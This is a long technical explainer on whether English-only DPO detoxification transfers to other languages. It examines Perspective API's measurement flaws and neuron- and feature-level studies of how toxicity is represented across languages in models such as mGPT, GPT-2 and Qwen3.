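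Toxicity scores alone may not show what a model has learned to write, so one member of Neplenbroek's team and an outside annotator read some of the output. They read the 100 most toxic and 100 least toxic continuations from each model, in English and two other languages, and then what the tuned models wrote for the same prompts.

After DPO, models often treated an abusive prompt as a quotation and continued it as a news report. Gemma 2 9B, for example, followed an antisemitic threat in Italian with a headline about antisemitic threats in Italy. This is a real improvement, but the tuned Llama 3.1 continued an abusive letter to Jewish people by accusing them of stealing "our heritage", which is hateful even though it contains no slur. According to *Bye Bye Perspective API*, the classifier systematically misses implicit hate of this kind.

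The classifier's errors also differ between languages. *Bye Bye Perspective API* cites a 2021 study in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97. At a threshold of 0.5, the Hindi word would not count as toxic before or after tuning. If tuning led a model to replace insults the classifier detects with ones it misses, Hindi toxicity would appear to fall. Jigsaw has changed its model since 2021, so the gap may be smaller now. In German, the classifier appears to err in the other direction, rating text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages.

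These errors make comparisons between languages unreliable. Before tuning, Aya 23 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.742 in English but an average of 0.541 in the other languages. The model may have been more abusive in English, but the classifier may also have caught more of the English abuse. Comparing the same language before and after tuning is more reliable, since many of the classifier's errors affect both scores.

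Classifiers also rate some harmless text as toxic. Perspective API gives high scores to some harmless text about gay people, to reclaimed slurs and to African-American English. A model can therefore lower its score by not mentioning certain groups or by avoiding certain ways of speaking. Toxicity scores would also not detect another possible side effect. Dan and colleagues warn that detoxification could push text in low-resource languages towards generic, formal or English-like language, because models represent these languages less well.

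### What a score of 0.9 means

Gehman and colleagues read English scores as probabilities. As *Bye Bye Perspective API* points out, however, Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half harmless. If the real share of toxic text is $b$, a score of $s$ corresponds to these odds that a text is toxic:

$$\frac{P(\text{toxic} \mid s)}{P(\text{harmless} \mid s)} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{b}{1-b}$$

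This assumes that the scores are accurate for the balanced dataset and that the new text differs from it only in the share that is toxic. Suppose 3% of a model's continuations are toxic. A continuation with a score of 0.9 then has a 22% probability of being toxic (odds of about 0.28). If tuning reduces the toxic share to 0.2%, that probability falls to 1.8%.

So a larger share of the texts above the threshold are likely to be false alarms after tuning than before, which would make the measured reduction smaller than the real one. Missed insults could have the opposite effect. Determining which error matters more would require human ratings of the continuations in each language.

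### Translated prompts and a changing classifier

The prompts also limit the results, because most of RTP-LX was adapted from English. Neplenbroek and colleagues acknowledge that such tests probably miss forms of toxicity specific to other cultures, and RTP-LX has too few culture-specific prompts to make up for this. Suppose toxicity probability fell from 50% to 5% on 900 adapted prompts but stayed at 50% on 100 local ones. The overall figure would fall to 9.5%, which would look like a large improvement even though nothing had changed on the local prompts.

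PolygloToxicityPrompts avoids translation by drawing its prompts from text that people originally wrote in each of its 17 languages. Neplenbroek and colleagues left it out because they lacked the computing power. Many people combine Hindi and English in one sentence, and Dan and colleagues find that detectors are less reliable on such mixed-language text because there is little data for training and testing them.

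Jigsaw also retrained Perspective API over time without publishing version numbers. *Bye Bye Perspective API* reports that when researchers rescored the RealToxicityPrompts collection with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Models can therefore appear to improve between two papers only because the classifier changed. The risk is small within one experiment if the researchers score all the outputs at about the same time.

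As of October 2026, Perspective API is still in service, but Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access and larger quotas in February and will not help users move to another tool when it closes. *Bye Bye Perspective API* has released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets to preserve a record. Researchers can run a new classifier on these texts and see where its scores differ from Perspective's, but they can't use the archive to score a new model's output.

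None of the existing replacements is ideal. Detoxify, an open classifier, covers seven languages and was trained on Jigsaw's data, so its scores reflect Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the name. Guard models such as Llama Guard take their definition of harm from a prompt, so two teams can use the same model and measure different things. *Bye Bye Perspective API* recommends human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers whose weights are public.

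### Detoxifying in the target language

Neplenbroek and colleagues conclude that developers should detoxify a model in the language people will use it in, especially if that language has little pretraining data. Their experiments did not test this, since all their training data was English. Training in the target language could protect language consistency, because the model would be trained to write in that language and to avoid abuse at the same time.

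Computing time is not the main obstacle. One DPO run took about 12 hours on a single A100, a processor common in AI research. Separate runs for 16 languages would take about eight days on the same machine. Finding the data is harder. Dan and colleagues list several collections of toxic sentences with neutral rewrites:

| Collection | Languages | Size |
|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox | English | over 10,000 pairs |
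| MultiParaDetox | Russian, Ukrainian, Spanish | 16,400 pairs in total |
| SynthDetox-M | German, French, Spanish, Russian | 16,000 machine-written pairs in total |
| TextDetox 2024 | nine, including Hindi, Arabic and Amharic | 1,000 pairs per language |

The English set used for DPO has about 25 times as many pairs as TextDetox has for Hindi. Developers could use the TextDetox pairs for DPO by treating the neutral rewrite as preferred and the toxic sentence as dispreferred, although these pairs lack the shared prompt that DPO normally needs. Beniwal and colleagues had such pairs in seven languages but trained only on the neutral sentences.

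In their experiments, training a model on text in a language did not always reduce its toxicity in that language. Training Aya Expanse on Spanish reduced its Spanish toxicity from 28 to 12, but training it on Hindi raised its Hindi toxicity from 19 to 32. Training it on the Spanish sentences instead reduced its Hindi toxicity to 13. There were only 300 sentences per language, so differences between the texts may explain much of this.

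Retrieval, an older alternative to changing the model's weights, gives the model access to an external collection of text while it writes. Ermis, Pozzobon and colleagues studied it in *From One to Many* (2024), and Beniwal and colleagues report that it worked better than fine-tuning in languages with a moderate amount of data. Retrieval still requires suitable text in each language. Developers can also translate a response into English, detoxify it and translate it back, but Dan and colleagues warn that this can change the meaning and remove culturally important nuances.

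Machine-written preference pairs could reduce the work of collecting data. Lee and colleagues' method for making the English pairs could work in Hindi with a model that writes good Hindi and a classifier that recognises Hindi abuse. It would be hardest to use in low-resource languages, which often have neither a fluent model nor an abuse classifier.

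## The explanation by shared toxicity neurons

English-only tuning can change a model's Hindi output only through weights that both languages use. Li and colleagues trace the effect in mGPT to a small group of neurons. According to them, these neurons help the model produce toxic words in many languages, and English tuning makes them less active.

### Feed-forward layers as sums of neurons

A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. In each layer, attention first adds information from earlier tokens, then a feed-forward layer processes each token separately and adds its output. After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary and gives the best matches the highest probability of coming next.

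A feed-forward layer contains thousands of neurons. Neuron $j$ has a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$, both of which are weights of the model. If $x$ is the residual stream that reaches the layer, the layer adds

$$\text{FF}(x) = \sum_j a_j\, v_j, \qquad a_j = \phi(k_j \cdot x)$$

The dot product $k_j \cdot x$ is large when the residual stream points in the same direction as the key vector. The function $\phi$ turns this product into an activation $a_j$, which stays near zero unless the product is positive. The neuron then adds its value vector, scaled by $a_j$, to the residual stream.

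A value vector makes some tokens more likely and others less. Let $e_w$ be the vocabulary vector for token $w$. Adding $a_j v_j$ to the residual stream multiplies that token's weight by $\exp(a_j\, e_w \cdot v_j)$, before the model rescales all the weights to sum to one. The dot product $e_w \cdot v_j$ is the same for every prompt, so researchers can rank the vocabulary by it and list the tokens that a neuron promotes. The list is less reliable for neurons in early layers, because later layers process their output further.

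### An invented neuron in two languages

Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers. The first measures how hostile the text is, and the second is 1 for English and −1 for Hindi. (The numbers in a real model don't have such clear meanings.) The prompt "You are a fool, and" gives (1.5, 1), and its Hindi translation, "Tum bevakoof ho, aur", gives (1.2, −1).

One neuron has the key vector (2, 0), so its activation depends on hostility but not on language. If $\phi$ leaves positive numbers unchanged, the neuron's activation is 3.0 for the English prompt and 2.4 for the Hindi one. Its value vector has a dot product of 0.5 with "idiot" and 0.4 with "bevakoof". After the English prompt, the neuron therefore multiplies the odds of "idiot" relative to a word it doesn't affect by $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5.

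DPO on English pairs then slightly changes earlier layers, which lowers the hostility number by 1 in both languages. The neuron's own weights stay the same.

| Word and prompt | Activation | Effect on the odds of the word |
|---|---|---|
| "idiot" after the English prompt | 3.0 → 1.0 | × 4.5 → × 1.6 |
| "bevakoof" after the Hindi prompt | 2.4 → 0.4 | × 2.6 → × 1.2 |

The Hindi insult becomes less likely although the training data contained no Hindi. This would not have happened if the model had represented Hindi hostility with a third number that English training did not change. The effect could also be weaker in Hindi. If the earlier layers lowered the hostility number by only 0.3 for Hindi text, the activation would fall to 1.8 and the neuron would still double the odds of the insult.

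### The argument in four premises

The explanation by Li and colleagues requires four things to be true:

1. DPO lowers the activity of certain neurons.
2. The value vectors of these neurons promote toxic words in several languages.
3. Their key vectors respond to toxic prompts in several languages.
4. The lower activity is what reduces toxicity.

Li and colleagues call the combination of multilingual value and key vectors "dual multilinguality". Dual multilinguality could exist without explaining their result, because DPO might reduce toxicity mainly through other parts of the model.

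### English evidence from GPT-2

The idea that DPO reduces the activation of toxic neurons comes from Lee and colleagues, who studied GPT-2 medium in English. They first trained a probe, a classifier consisting of a single vector, on Jigsaw's labelled comments. The vector's dot product with the final residual stream, averaged over a text, gives the probability that the text is toxic. The probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly.

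GPT-2 medium has 24 layers with 4,096 neurons each. Lee and colleagues selected the 128 value vectors with the highest cosine similarity to the probe, a measure that is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Many of these vectors promote swear words, insults or sexual terms. On 1,199 prompts that tend to produce extremely toxic text, subtracting one of these vectors from the final residual stream reduced average toxicity from 0.453 to 0.305, while DPO reduced it to 0.208.

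DPO barely changed the weights. Each set of weights, including the key and value vectors of the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before DPO. Yet the toxic neurons became less active. Since their key vectors were almost unchanged, the drop had to come from a change in the residual stream that reached them. Lee and colleagues found that the residual stream had shifted consistently away from the region where these neurons fire.

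Many small changes in earlier layers add up to this shift. GPT-2 uses a version of $\phi$ called GELU, which returns a slightly negative number for most negative inputs. Most neurons have negative inputs at any given moment, so the model multiplies their value vectors by small negative numbers. If DPO moves a value vector by 0.01 in the hostile direction and the neuron's activation is −0.1, the neuron lowers the hostility number by an extra 0.001. A thousand such neurons would produce the shift of −1 in the invented example. Lee and colleagues suspect that DPO makes many small changes because the comparison with the reference model discourages larger ones.

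They also made a few of the toxic neurons in the tuned model easier to activate. Toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, and perplexity hardly changed. DPO had therefore suppressed these neurons' ability to produce toxic text without erasing it. But the experiment doesn't establish that DPO reduced toxicity by quieting them, because strong enough activity in these neurons might overcome a safeguard elsewhere in the model.

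### Finding 36 neurons in mGPT

Li and colleagues applied the same approach to mGPT, which has 24 layers of 8,192 neurons, or 196,608 in total. They again trained an English probe on Jigsaw comments. It classified 94% of held-out comments correctly, but labeling every comment harmless would have been right about 90% of the time. On a separate test set, it ranked a random toxic comment above a random harmless one about 86% of the time.

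Li and colleagues took the 100 value vectors closest to the probe as candidates. To find which were active, they had mGPT continue the English prompts in RTP-LX and averaged each neuron's activation over the next 20 tokens. The average was above zero for 36 of the 100 neurons. They call these 36, about one neuron in 5,500, the actual sources of toxicity.

Both stages of selecting the neurons relied on English. A neuron that fires only on Hindi insults would not have passed the test with English prompts, even if its value vector was close to the probe. The method can therefore find shared neurons, but it can't determine how much of mGPT's Hindi toxicity comes from neurons specific to Hindi.

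### Toxic words in several languages

The evidence that the value vectors are multilingual is a list, for each of the 36 neurons, of the 30 tokens it promotes most. One neuron in layer 14 promotes words for sex and pornography in English, Spanish, French, Italian, Russian and other languages. Another promotes words for propaganda, corruption and fraud, some in Latin script and some in Cyrillic.

The evidence of sharing is good for neurons that promote both "sex" and its Russian or Arabic equivalent. Shared spellings can make a neuron's list of promoted words look multilingual, since a word like "amateur" exists in English, French and German, but they can't explain matches across different alphabets. Li and colleagues also selected the neurons with an English probe, so nothing in the procedure favoured neurons that promote Russian words.

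It does not extend to all 36 neurons. Li and colleagues gave each neuron a theme and marked 16 of them "N/A". Several of these 16 promote only fragments, such as single capital letters or word endings like "-es" and "-en". Some other neurons have themes that are not obviously toxic, including exclamations and legislation terms. Five have the theme "sexual content". None has insults or slurs as its theme, although the test prompts contain many of both.

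Even the neurons with a clear theme can promote harmless words. One of the five neurons for sexual content mostly promotes words for women and girls in about a dozen languages. Making it less active might reduce sexually abusive text, but it might also make the model less likely to mention women.

### Responses to prompts in several languages

Li and colleagues tested whether the key vectors are multilingual by having mGPT continue RTP-LX prompts in all 17 languages and measuring the average activation of the 36 neurons. Before DPO, the average was positive in many of the languages. After DPO on English pairs, it was lower in every language. The neurons were selected using only English prompts, so the results for the other 16 languages are a real test of whether the vectors are multilingual.

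The experiment does not show what the neurons respond to. Li and colleagues do not report activations for harmless prompts. A neuron that promotes "-es" and "-en" probably fires on a lot of ordinary text, so its activity after a Hindi insult would not mean that it detects insults. Comparing activations on toxic Hindi sentences and neutral rewrites of them would show whether the neurons respond to the abuse or just to Hindi.

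The activations also come from text that the model wrote itself. If the neurons respond partly to the preceding text, the less toxic text that mGPT writes after DPO would lower their activity even if DPO had changed other parts of the model. The drop in activity could then be a result of the lower toxicity as well as a cause. Lee and colleagues also averaged activations over generated text. Feeding the model the same fixed text before and after DPO would remove this ambiguity.

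### Lowering the activations by hand

Li and colleagues also changed the activations directly. In one demonstration, they raised the activations of four neurons for sexual content by 5 and prompted mGPT with "I want to" in English, Chinese, French and Spanish. The unedited model's continuations were harmless; in French, for example, it completed the sentence with "to be a good man". The edited model produced sexually explicit text in all four languages.

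In the main experiment, lowering the activations of all 36 neurons, without any tuning, reduced average toxicity across the 17 languages by 82%, from 0.175 to 0.032. DPO had reduced it by 77%, from a starting value of 0.121. The starting values differ partly because the neuron experiment used greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most probable next token. The two percentages therefore aren't strictly comparable, but they are close enough to show that changing a tiny part of the network can reduce toxicity about as much as DPO does.

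This is strong evidence that the neurons can influence toxicity in other languages, but weaker evidence about what DPO does, because Li and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount from each activation instead of setting it to its value after DPO. GELU's output never falls below about −0.17, but subtracting from it can push an activation far lower. A strongly negative activation reverses the value vector, so a neuron that normally promotes sexual words would suppress them.

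Li and colleagues report no results for editing 36 randomly chosen neurons and no fluency scores for the edited model. Both would make the result easier to interpret, because a large change to a few neurons can make text incoherent, and incoherent text often gets a low toxicity score. It would also help to edit the 16 neurons marked "N/A" separately from those with toxic themes. If editing only those 16 reduced toxicity, the reason could not be that they promote recognisably toxic words.

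### How much of DPO's effect toxic neurons explain

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested whether DPO works mainly by reducing the activation of toxic neurons. They used the same English preference pairs and 1,199 prompts as Lee and colleagues, on GPT-2 medium, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B. The three newer models use a gated feed-forward layer, in which a second dot product also scales each activation, but the output is still a weighted sum of value vectors.

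Yang and colleagues used activation patching, which sets chosen neurons in the original model to their average activation after DPO and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. If DPO works through those neurons, the patched model should be nearly as non-toxic as the tuned one. They patched the 256 neurons whose value vectors were closest to a toxicity probe and scored the output with Detoxify.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's reduction |
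|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |

Yang and colleagues also used a stricter definition, counting only neurons with a toxic word among their ten most promoted tokens. They found 59 such neurons in GPT-2 and between 3 and 14 in the other models. Patching these neurons reproduced an even smaller share of DPO's effect, about 20% in GPT-2 and at most 2% in the other models.

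Defining toxicity neurons more broadly did not always make patching more effective. In Llama 3.1, about 61,000 neurons had value vectors that leaned towards toxicity, were active before DPO and added less toxicity afterwards. Patching all of them lowered the score only to 0.488, the same as patching 256. In Mistral, patching a similar group of about 71,000 neurons had less effect than patching the 256, so the neurons' effects do not simply add up.

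The percentages therefore depend on how one defines a toxic neuron and measures its effect, but all are below half. Two early versions of the work added up changes along the direction of a toxicity probe instead of patching neurons and measuring the toxicity of the text. Yang and colleagues attribute 4.9% of the reduction to less active toxic neurons in *Toxic Neurons Aren't Enough to Explain DPO* (2024), and *Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* gives 31.8%.

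### Small shifts in half the network

To find where the rest of the effect came from, Yang and colleagues calculated how much each neuron's contribution moved along the toxicity direction. With $w$ as the probe vector, the change for neuron $j$ is

$$\Delta_j = \big(a_j^{\text{before}}\, v_j^{\text{before}} - a_j^{\text{after}}\, v_j^{\text{after}}\big) \cdot \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

A positive $\Delta_j$ means the neuron adds less toxicity after DPO, or removes more. This was true of 52% to 58% of all neurons, depending on the model. The others moved the opposite way, and DPO's effect is the small difference between the total decrease in toxicity and the total increase.

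Yang and colleagues sorted the helpful neurons into four groups by whether each neuron's value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO.

| Direction of value vector | Activation before DPO | Change after DPO | Share in GPT-2 | Share in Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Falls | 6.9% | 25.4% |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | Falls further | 39.1% | 24.4% |
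| Away from toxicity | Positive | Rises | 3.2% | 24.6% |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Rises towards zero | 50.9% | 25.5% |

Lee and colleagues' account covers only the kind of neuron in the top row. Patching all four groups reduced toxicity to between 0.138 and 0.278. Toxicity was lower than with DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral, and slightly higher in Llama and Gemma.

That agreement with DPO is less surprising than it looks, because the four groups cover every combination of the two signs. Together they include every neuron that moved away from toxicity, about half of each network. Patching also left out the neurons that had moved towards toxicity, and when Yang and colleagues patched only those, toxicity rose in all four models. The experiment supports the claim that DPO's effect is spread across many neurons, but it doesn't establish four separate mechanisms.

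Another experiment is more convincing because it used no information from the tuned models. Yang and colleagues took the 55% of neurons in each group that were most closely aligned with the toxicity direction and changed their activations by 1%, lowering the toxic-aligned neurons and raising the others. Toxicity fell to 0.203 in GPT-2, 0.241 in Llama, 0.216 in Gemma and 0.125 in Mistral, at least as low as with DPO. However, the edited models were somewhat worse at reproducing the wording of real Wikipedia sentences. Small shifts coordinated across many neurons can therefore reduce toxicity at least as much as DPO does.

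The study also casts doubt on whether DPO targets toxic neurons. Across each network, the change in a neuron's activation barely correlated with how closely its value vector matched the probe. The correlation covers tens or hundreds of thousands of neurons, so it could miss a drop limited to the few hundred most toxic ones. But it gives no sign that DPO generally reduces neurons' activation in proportion to their toxicity.

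One limitation is the use of a single direction for all toxicity. In GPT-2, Yang and colleagues also extracted three separate directions, roughly for swearing, milder insults and sexual terms. About 75% of value vectors pointed towards one of these and away from another, so the same neuron can count as toxic by one direction and anti-toxic by another. This matters for mGPT because its neurons with the clearest themes are about sex, while the test prompts cover many other kinds of abuse.

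Andrew Lee, who led the GPT-2 study, was not an author of the workshop paper that reported the 4.9%. He is a co-author of the longer study, which calls his earlier explanation incomplete, and this is the closest the original team has come to replying. Li and colleagues published their explanation before these results and don't appear to have responded since.

Lee and colleagues and Yang and colleagues disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Lee and colleagues had found that DPO makes tiny changes throughout the network, but they thought these changes reduced toxicity by steering the residual stream away from a few toxic neurons. Yang and colleagues find that most of the reduction in toxicity does not pass through those neurons.

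Their experiments were in English and did not include mGPT. Of their four models, GPT-2 has the feed-forward design closest to mGPT's, and toxic neurons explained more of the toxicity reduction in GPT-2 than in the other three. The share in mGPT could therefore be well above the 3% in Llama. Researchers could measure it by setting the 36 neurons to their activations after DPO, separately for each language, and checking how much of the reduction remains. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published this test.

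### A shared direction instead of shared neurons

English tuning could still affect Hindi through shared representations if the 36 neurons play only a small part. *MetaSteer* (2026) describes DPO as adding a roughly constant vector $d$ to the model's final state:

$$h_{\text{DPO}}(x) \approx h_0(x) + \alpha\, d$$

Here $h_0(x)$ is the state before tuning and $\alpha$ sets the size of the shift. For a single choice between two next tokens, the gap between their log-probabilities is a dot product of the final state with a fixed vector, so the most direct way to widen the gap is to move the state along that vector. Each pair of tokens has its own vector, so the common direction is an approximation, and *MetaSteer* acknowledges that this argument doesn't prove that one direction works for all examples.

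If it holds, English DPO reduces Hindi toxicity only if the tuned model makes a similar shift when it reads Hindi and Hindi abuse lies along roughly the same direction as English abuse. The invented neuron is also consistent with this explanation. Lowering the hostility number by 1 would affect the neuron in the table and the many others whose key vectors respond to that number.

The results for mGPT partly support both conditions. The activity of the 36 neurons fell in all 17 languages, which suggests that the shift occurs outside English. An English probe also found value vectors that promote Russian and Arabic words, which suggests that at least some toxic concepts share a direction across languages. This version of the explanation depends on overlap between languages, which later studies have measured more directly, but not on a special set of neurons.

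A broad shift also fits other English experiments better than the silencing of a few neurons. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) used 426 prompts for which Pythia-1B, an open research model, predicted a toxic next word. It obtained a provisional prediction after each layer by comparing the residual stream with the vocabulary vectors. Both the original model and the version tuned with DPO began to promote toxic words at around layer 10, and the promotion increased sharply afterwards. If DPO had silenced the neurons responsible, toxic words should not have gained so much support inside the tuned model. In a similar test on GPT-2, however, Lee and colleagues found that DPO greatly reduced the support for a common swear word, so the extent of the suppression evidently varies between models.

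In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026), Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Gemma on the same pairs, using a method designed to make toxic and harmless text indistinguishable inside the model. They report that this method made deep, localised changes to toxicity neurons, whereas the methods they compared it with, including DPO, did not.

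Toxicity is also located in different places in different models. Beniwal and Singh (2026), in *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, studied five models with about 1 to 3 billion parameters. The layers most sensitive to toxic text were near the start in TinyLlama and near the end in Llama 3.2 3B. Attention layers were involved in both. Editing the feed-forward layers lowered the share of unsafe responses by 6.4 percentage points in TinyLlama and 5.6 in Llama 3.2, while editing attention alone raised it by 4.6 and 3.6 points.

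These results support the focus on feed-forward layers, but they make it risky to generalise from mGPT. Li and colleagues searched for toxic neurons mainly in the smallest of their six models. Their explanation also covers only toxic wording, and a model may rely on quite different neurons when it refuses a harmful request.

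## How far languages share these representations, and which languages benefit

Li and colleagues found mGPT's 36 toxicity neurons by searching in English. More recent studies have identified relevant neurons or directions separately in each language and compared them.

### Units, directions and geometry

Two languages can share a representation to different degrees. They share units if the same neuron fires on English and Hindi insults. They share a direction if abusive text shifts the residual stream in the same direction in both languages, whichever neurons are active. They share only geometry if the representations of Hindi sentences are the same distances apart as those of their English translations, but the two sets are oriented differently.

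Similar geometry in English and Hindi is not enough for English tuning to work in Hindi, because abusive wording may shift the residual stream in a different direction in each language. Suppose abusive wording adds (1, 0) to the residual stream in English, and English tuning subtracts (1, 0) in every language. If abusive wording also adds (1, 0) in Hindi, the tuning cancels it. If it adds (0.6, 0.8), a vector of the same length, the tuning cancels 60% of the movement along that direction. If it adds (0, 1), the tuning cancels none of it, although abusive and harmless sentences are equally far apart in both languages.

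The usual measure of shared units is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items on both lists by the number on at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If the ten most toxicity-related units in English and the ten in Hindi have four in common, the lists contain 16 different units and the index is 4/16, or 0.25. The index looks low relative to the overlap, since lists with half their items in common score only 0.33. Even one match can be meaningful, because two random lists of ten from 32,000 units would have 0.003 units in common on average.

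### Toxicity features in Qwen3

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report by the developers of the Qwen models, compares languages using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each residual-stream vector $x$ as a sum of a few of them:

$$x \approx \sum_f z_f\, d_f$$

Here $d_f$ is a direction, which researchers call a feature, and $z_f$ is its strength, which is zero for most features. For Qwen3-1.7B, whose residual stream has 2,048 numbers, the dictionary has about 32,000 features, and only 50 or 100 are active for any token. A feature is not a part of the language model, and many neurons can contribute to it, so two languages can activate the same feature without sharing any neurons.

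The Qwen team used 2,000 toxic and 2,000 harmless texts in each of 13 languages, including Hindi, Arabic, Amharic and Tatar. They scored each feature by taking the share of toxic texts that activate it and subtracting the share of harmless texts that do. A feature active in 70% of toxic Hindi texts and 10% of harmless ones would score 0.6. They then compared the ten highest-scoring features for every pair of languages, layer by layer, in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B.

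The lists overlapped most between European languages and much less between distant ones. Overlap was highest in the middle layers of both models and somewhat higher in the larger one. The neurons in mGPT fit this pattern loosely. At least 20 of the 36 are in layers 8 to 17 of its 24 layers (counting from 0), compared with 15 if they were spread evenly.

The team also tested whether features found in English could detect toxicity in other languages. Their classifier labels a text toxic if any of the chosen features is active on any token. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of toxic texts that a classifier flags with the share of flagged texts that are toxic. Half the test texts were toxic, so a classifier that flagged every text would score 0.67, and scores near that level would mean that the English features were almost useless. The features scored above 0.90 on new English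 texts. They also worked well in Russian and French, less well in Arabic and Chinese, and worst in Amharic.

These results address two limitations of the neuron study. The Qwen team searched for features in each language separately, so English did not determine what they could find in Hindi. They also compared toxic text with harmless text in the same language, which Li and colleagues had not done for their neurons. The features that several languages share are therefore unlikely to be artefacts of an English probe or to respond to any text in those languages, toxic or not.

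The results are also evidence against a single set of toxicity representations that serves every language equally. If there were one, the lists would be nearly identical, and English features would work as well in Amharic as in French. The experiment measures only how the models process toxic input. The team did not test whether suppressing these features reduced the abuse the models generated, nor did they tune the models with DPO.

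A handful of features was enough to detect English toxicity, but Yang and colleagues found that DPO's effect was spread across about half of all neurons. Both findings can be true because thousands of neurons can each add a little to the same direction. Together, they fit the shared-direction explanation better than the one based on a few shared neurons.

### Aggression neurons in seven languages

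Basu, Das and colleagues (2026), in *SEDATE*, looked for individual neurons that respond to aggressive text. They studied base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5, along with Aya Expanse, in English, French, German, Spanish, Italian, Chinese and Japanese. If a neuron is active on a share $p_a$ of aggressive texts and $p_n$ of harmless ones, its selectivity depends on

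$$q = \frac{p_a}{p_a + p_n}, \qquad H = -q \ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q)$$

The entropy $H$ is highest, at 0.69, when a neuron responds equally often to aggressive and harmless texts. A neuron active on 60% of aggressive texts and 20% of harmless ones has an $H$ of 0.56. If it were active on only 2% of the harmless texts, $H$ would be 0.14. For each language, Basu and colleagues kept the neurons with the lowest $H$ among those that preferred aggressive text. They defined the core as the neurons kept for all seven languages.

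They define the overlap between two languages as the Jaccard index of their lists, but they do not report its values or the size of the core. A core shows that the languages share some neurons, but not how many. For example, seven lists of 1,000 neurons each could have a core of 20 neurons and little else in common, and the Jaccard index for each pair would then be about 0.01.

The selection rule also doesn't account for how often a neuron is active. A neuron that fires on one of the 3,745 aggressive texts and none of the 4,577 harmless ones gets an $H$ of 0, the best possible score, although it could hardly affect the model's output.

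The texts are another problem. The aggressive ones come from TechHazardQA, a collection of harmful questions, and a language model wrote the harmless ones. Basu and colleagues machine-translated both sets from English, so any difference in topic or style between them would carry over into all seven languages. A neuron that responds to technical vocabulary could therefore end up in the core even if it has nothing to do with aggression.

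A side effect of a system built by Basu and colleagues supports this concern. The system monitors the core while a model writes and intervenes when the core is unusually active. It made Aya Expanse's news summaries worse, lowering their similarity to reference summaries from 29.8 to 24.6 on a 100-point scale. Basu and colleagues attribute this to reports of crime and violence, which can activate the core's neurons. The core thus responds at least partly to violent subject matter, even when nobody is being aggressive.

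The system also reduced harmful answers in languages other than English. In the base version of Llama 3.1, the share of responses that a guard model judged unsafe fell by 51 percentage points in English and by 29 to 39 points in the other six languages. Harm scores also fell in Korean, Portuguese, Russian and Arabic, which Basu and colleagues had not used to choose the neurons. Since the system acts only when the core is active enough, some of the neurons must respond to harmful text in these languages too. Scores on a reading test in all 11 languages hardly changed in six of the seven models, so the neurons do not seem to respond to all text.

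The size of these reductions is little evidence of what the neurons do, because dampening the core is only part of the intervention. The system also pushes the residual stream towards harmless text and, if the activity stays high, replaces the answer with a fixed refusal. Basu and colleagues do not report results for dampening alone, which they say tends to produce degenerate or evasive text. Suppressing the 36 neurons in mGPT could have the same effect. *SEDATE* therefore supports the claim that some neurons respond to harmful content in many languages, but it does not establish that these neurons produce toxic words.

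### Neurons that respond and neurons that matter

Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, tested the difference between a neuron responding to content and affecting output. They studied stereotypes in English, Chinese, German and Filipino in three instruction-tuned models. One method selects neurons by entropy, much as *SEDATE* does, but first discards rarely active neurons. The other raises a neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in small steps and adds up the effect on the model's preference for a stereotyped answer.

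Silencing the neurons chosen by entropy reduced bias by only 1% to 20%, depending on the model, while silencing those chosen by their effect on the answer reduced it by 22% to 85%. If aggression neurons behave similarly, many neurons in the *SEDATE* core may detect harmful content without doing much to produce it.

With the more effective method, Gamboa and colleagues found that pairs of languages shared 6.6% to 30.6% of their 500 bias neurons (a Jaccard index of 0.03 to 0.18). Pairs of well-resourced languages, such as English and Chinese, tended to share more than pairs such as English and Filipino.

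These figures are for bias, not toxicity, and a stereotype about nationality may depend on culture more than an insult does. The bias neurons were also concentrated in the deepest layers, where the Qwen team found less overlap between languages than in the middle ones, so the method may select neurons from the part of the network that languages share least. Still, the study shows that a model can produce a similar fault in two languages with largely different neurons, so the multilingual neurons in mGPT may not be typical of every kind of harmful output.

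### Predicting benefit by sentence retrieval

If sharing explains why English detoxification works elsewhere, languages that the model represents more like English should benefit more. Li and colleagues tested this with bilingual sentence retrieval, which measures how well a model's representations match sentences to their translations. For Hindi, the procedure is as follows:

1. Take 200 toxic English prompts from RTP-LX and their Hindi translations.
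2. Give each prompt to the model and record a vector for the whole sentence at every layer.
3. At each layer, find the English vector closest to each Hindi vector.
4. Count the share of Hindi sentences for which the closest English sentence is the correct translation.
5. Average this accuracy over all layers.

A random guess would be right 0.5% of the time. High accuracy means the model represents a sentence more by its meaning than by its language. If a Hindi insult and its English translation have similar vectors, neurons respond similarly to them, so a detoxification change learned in English should affect both.

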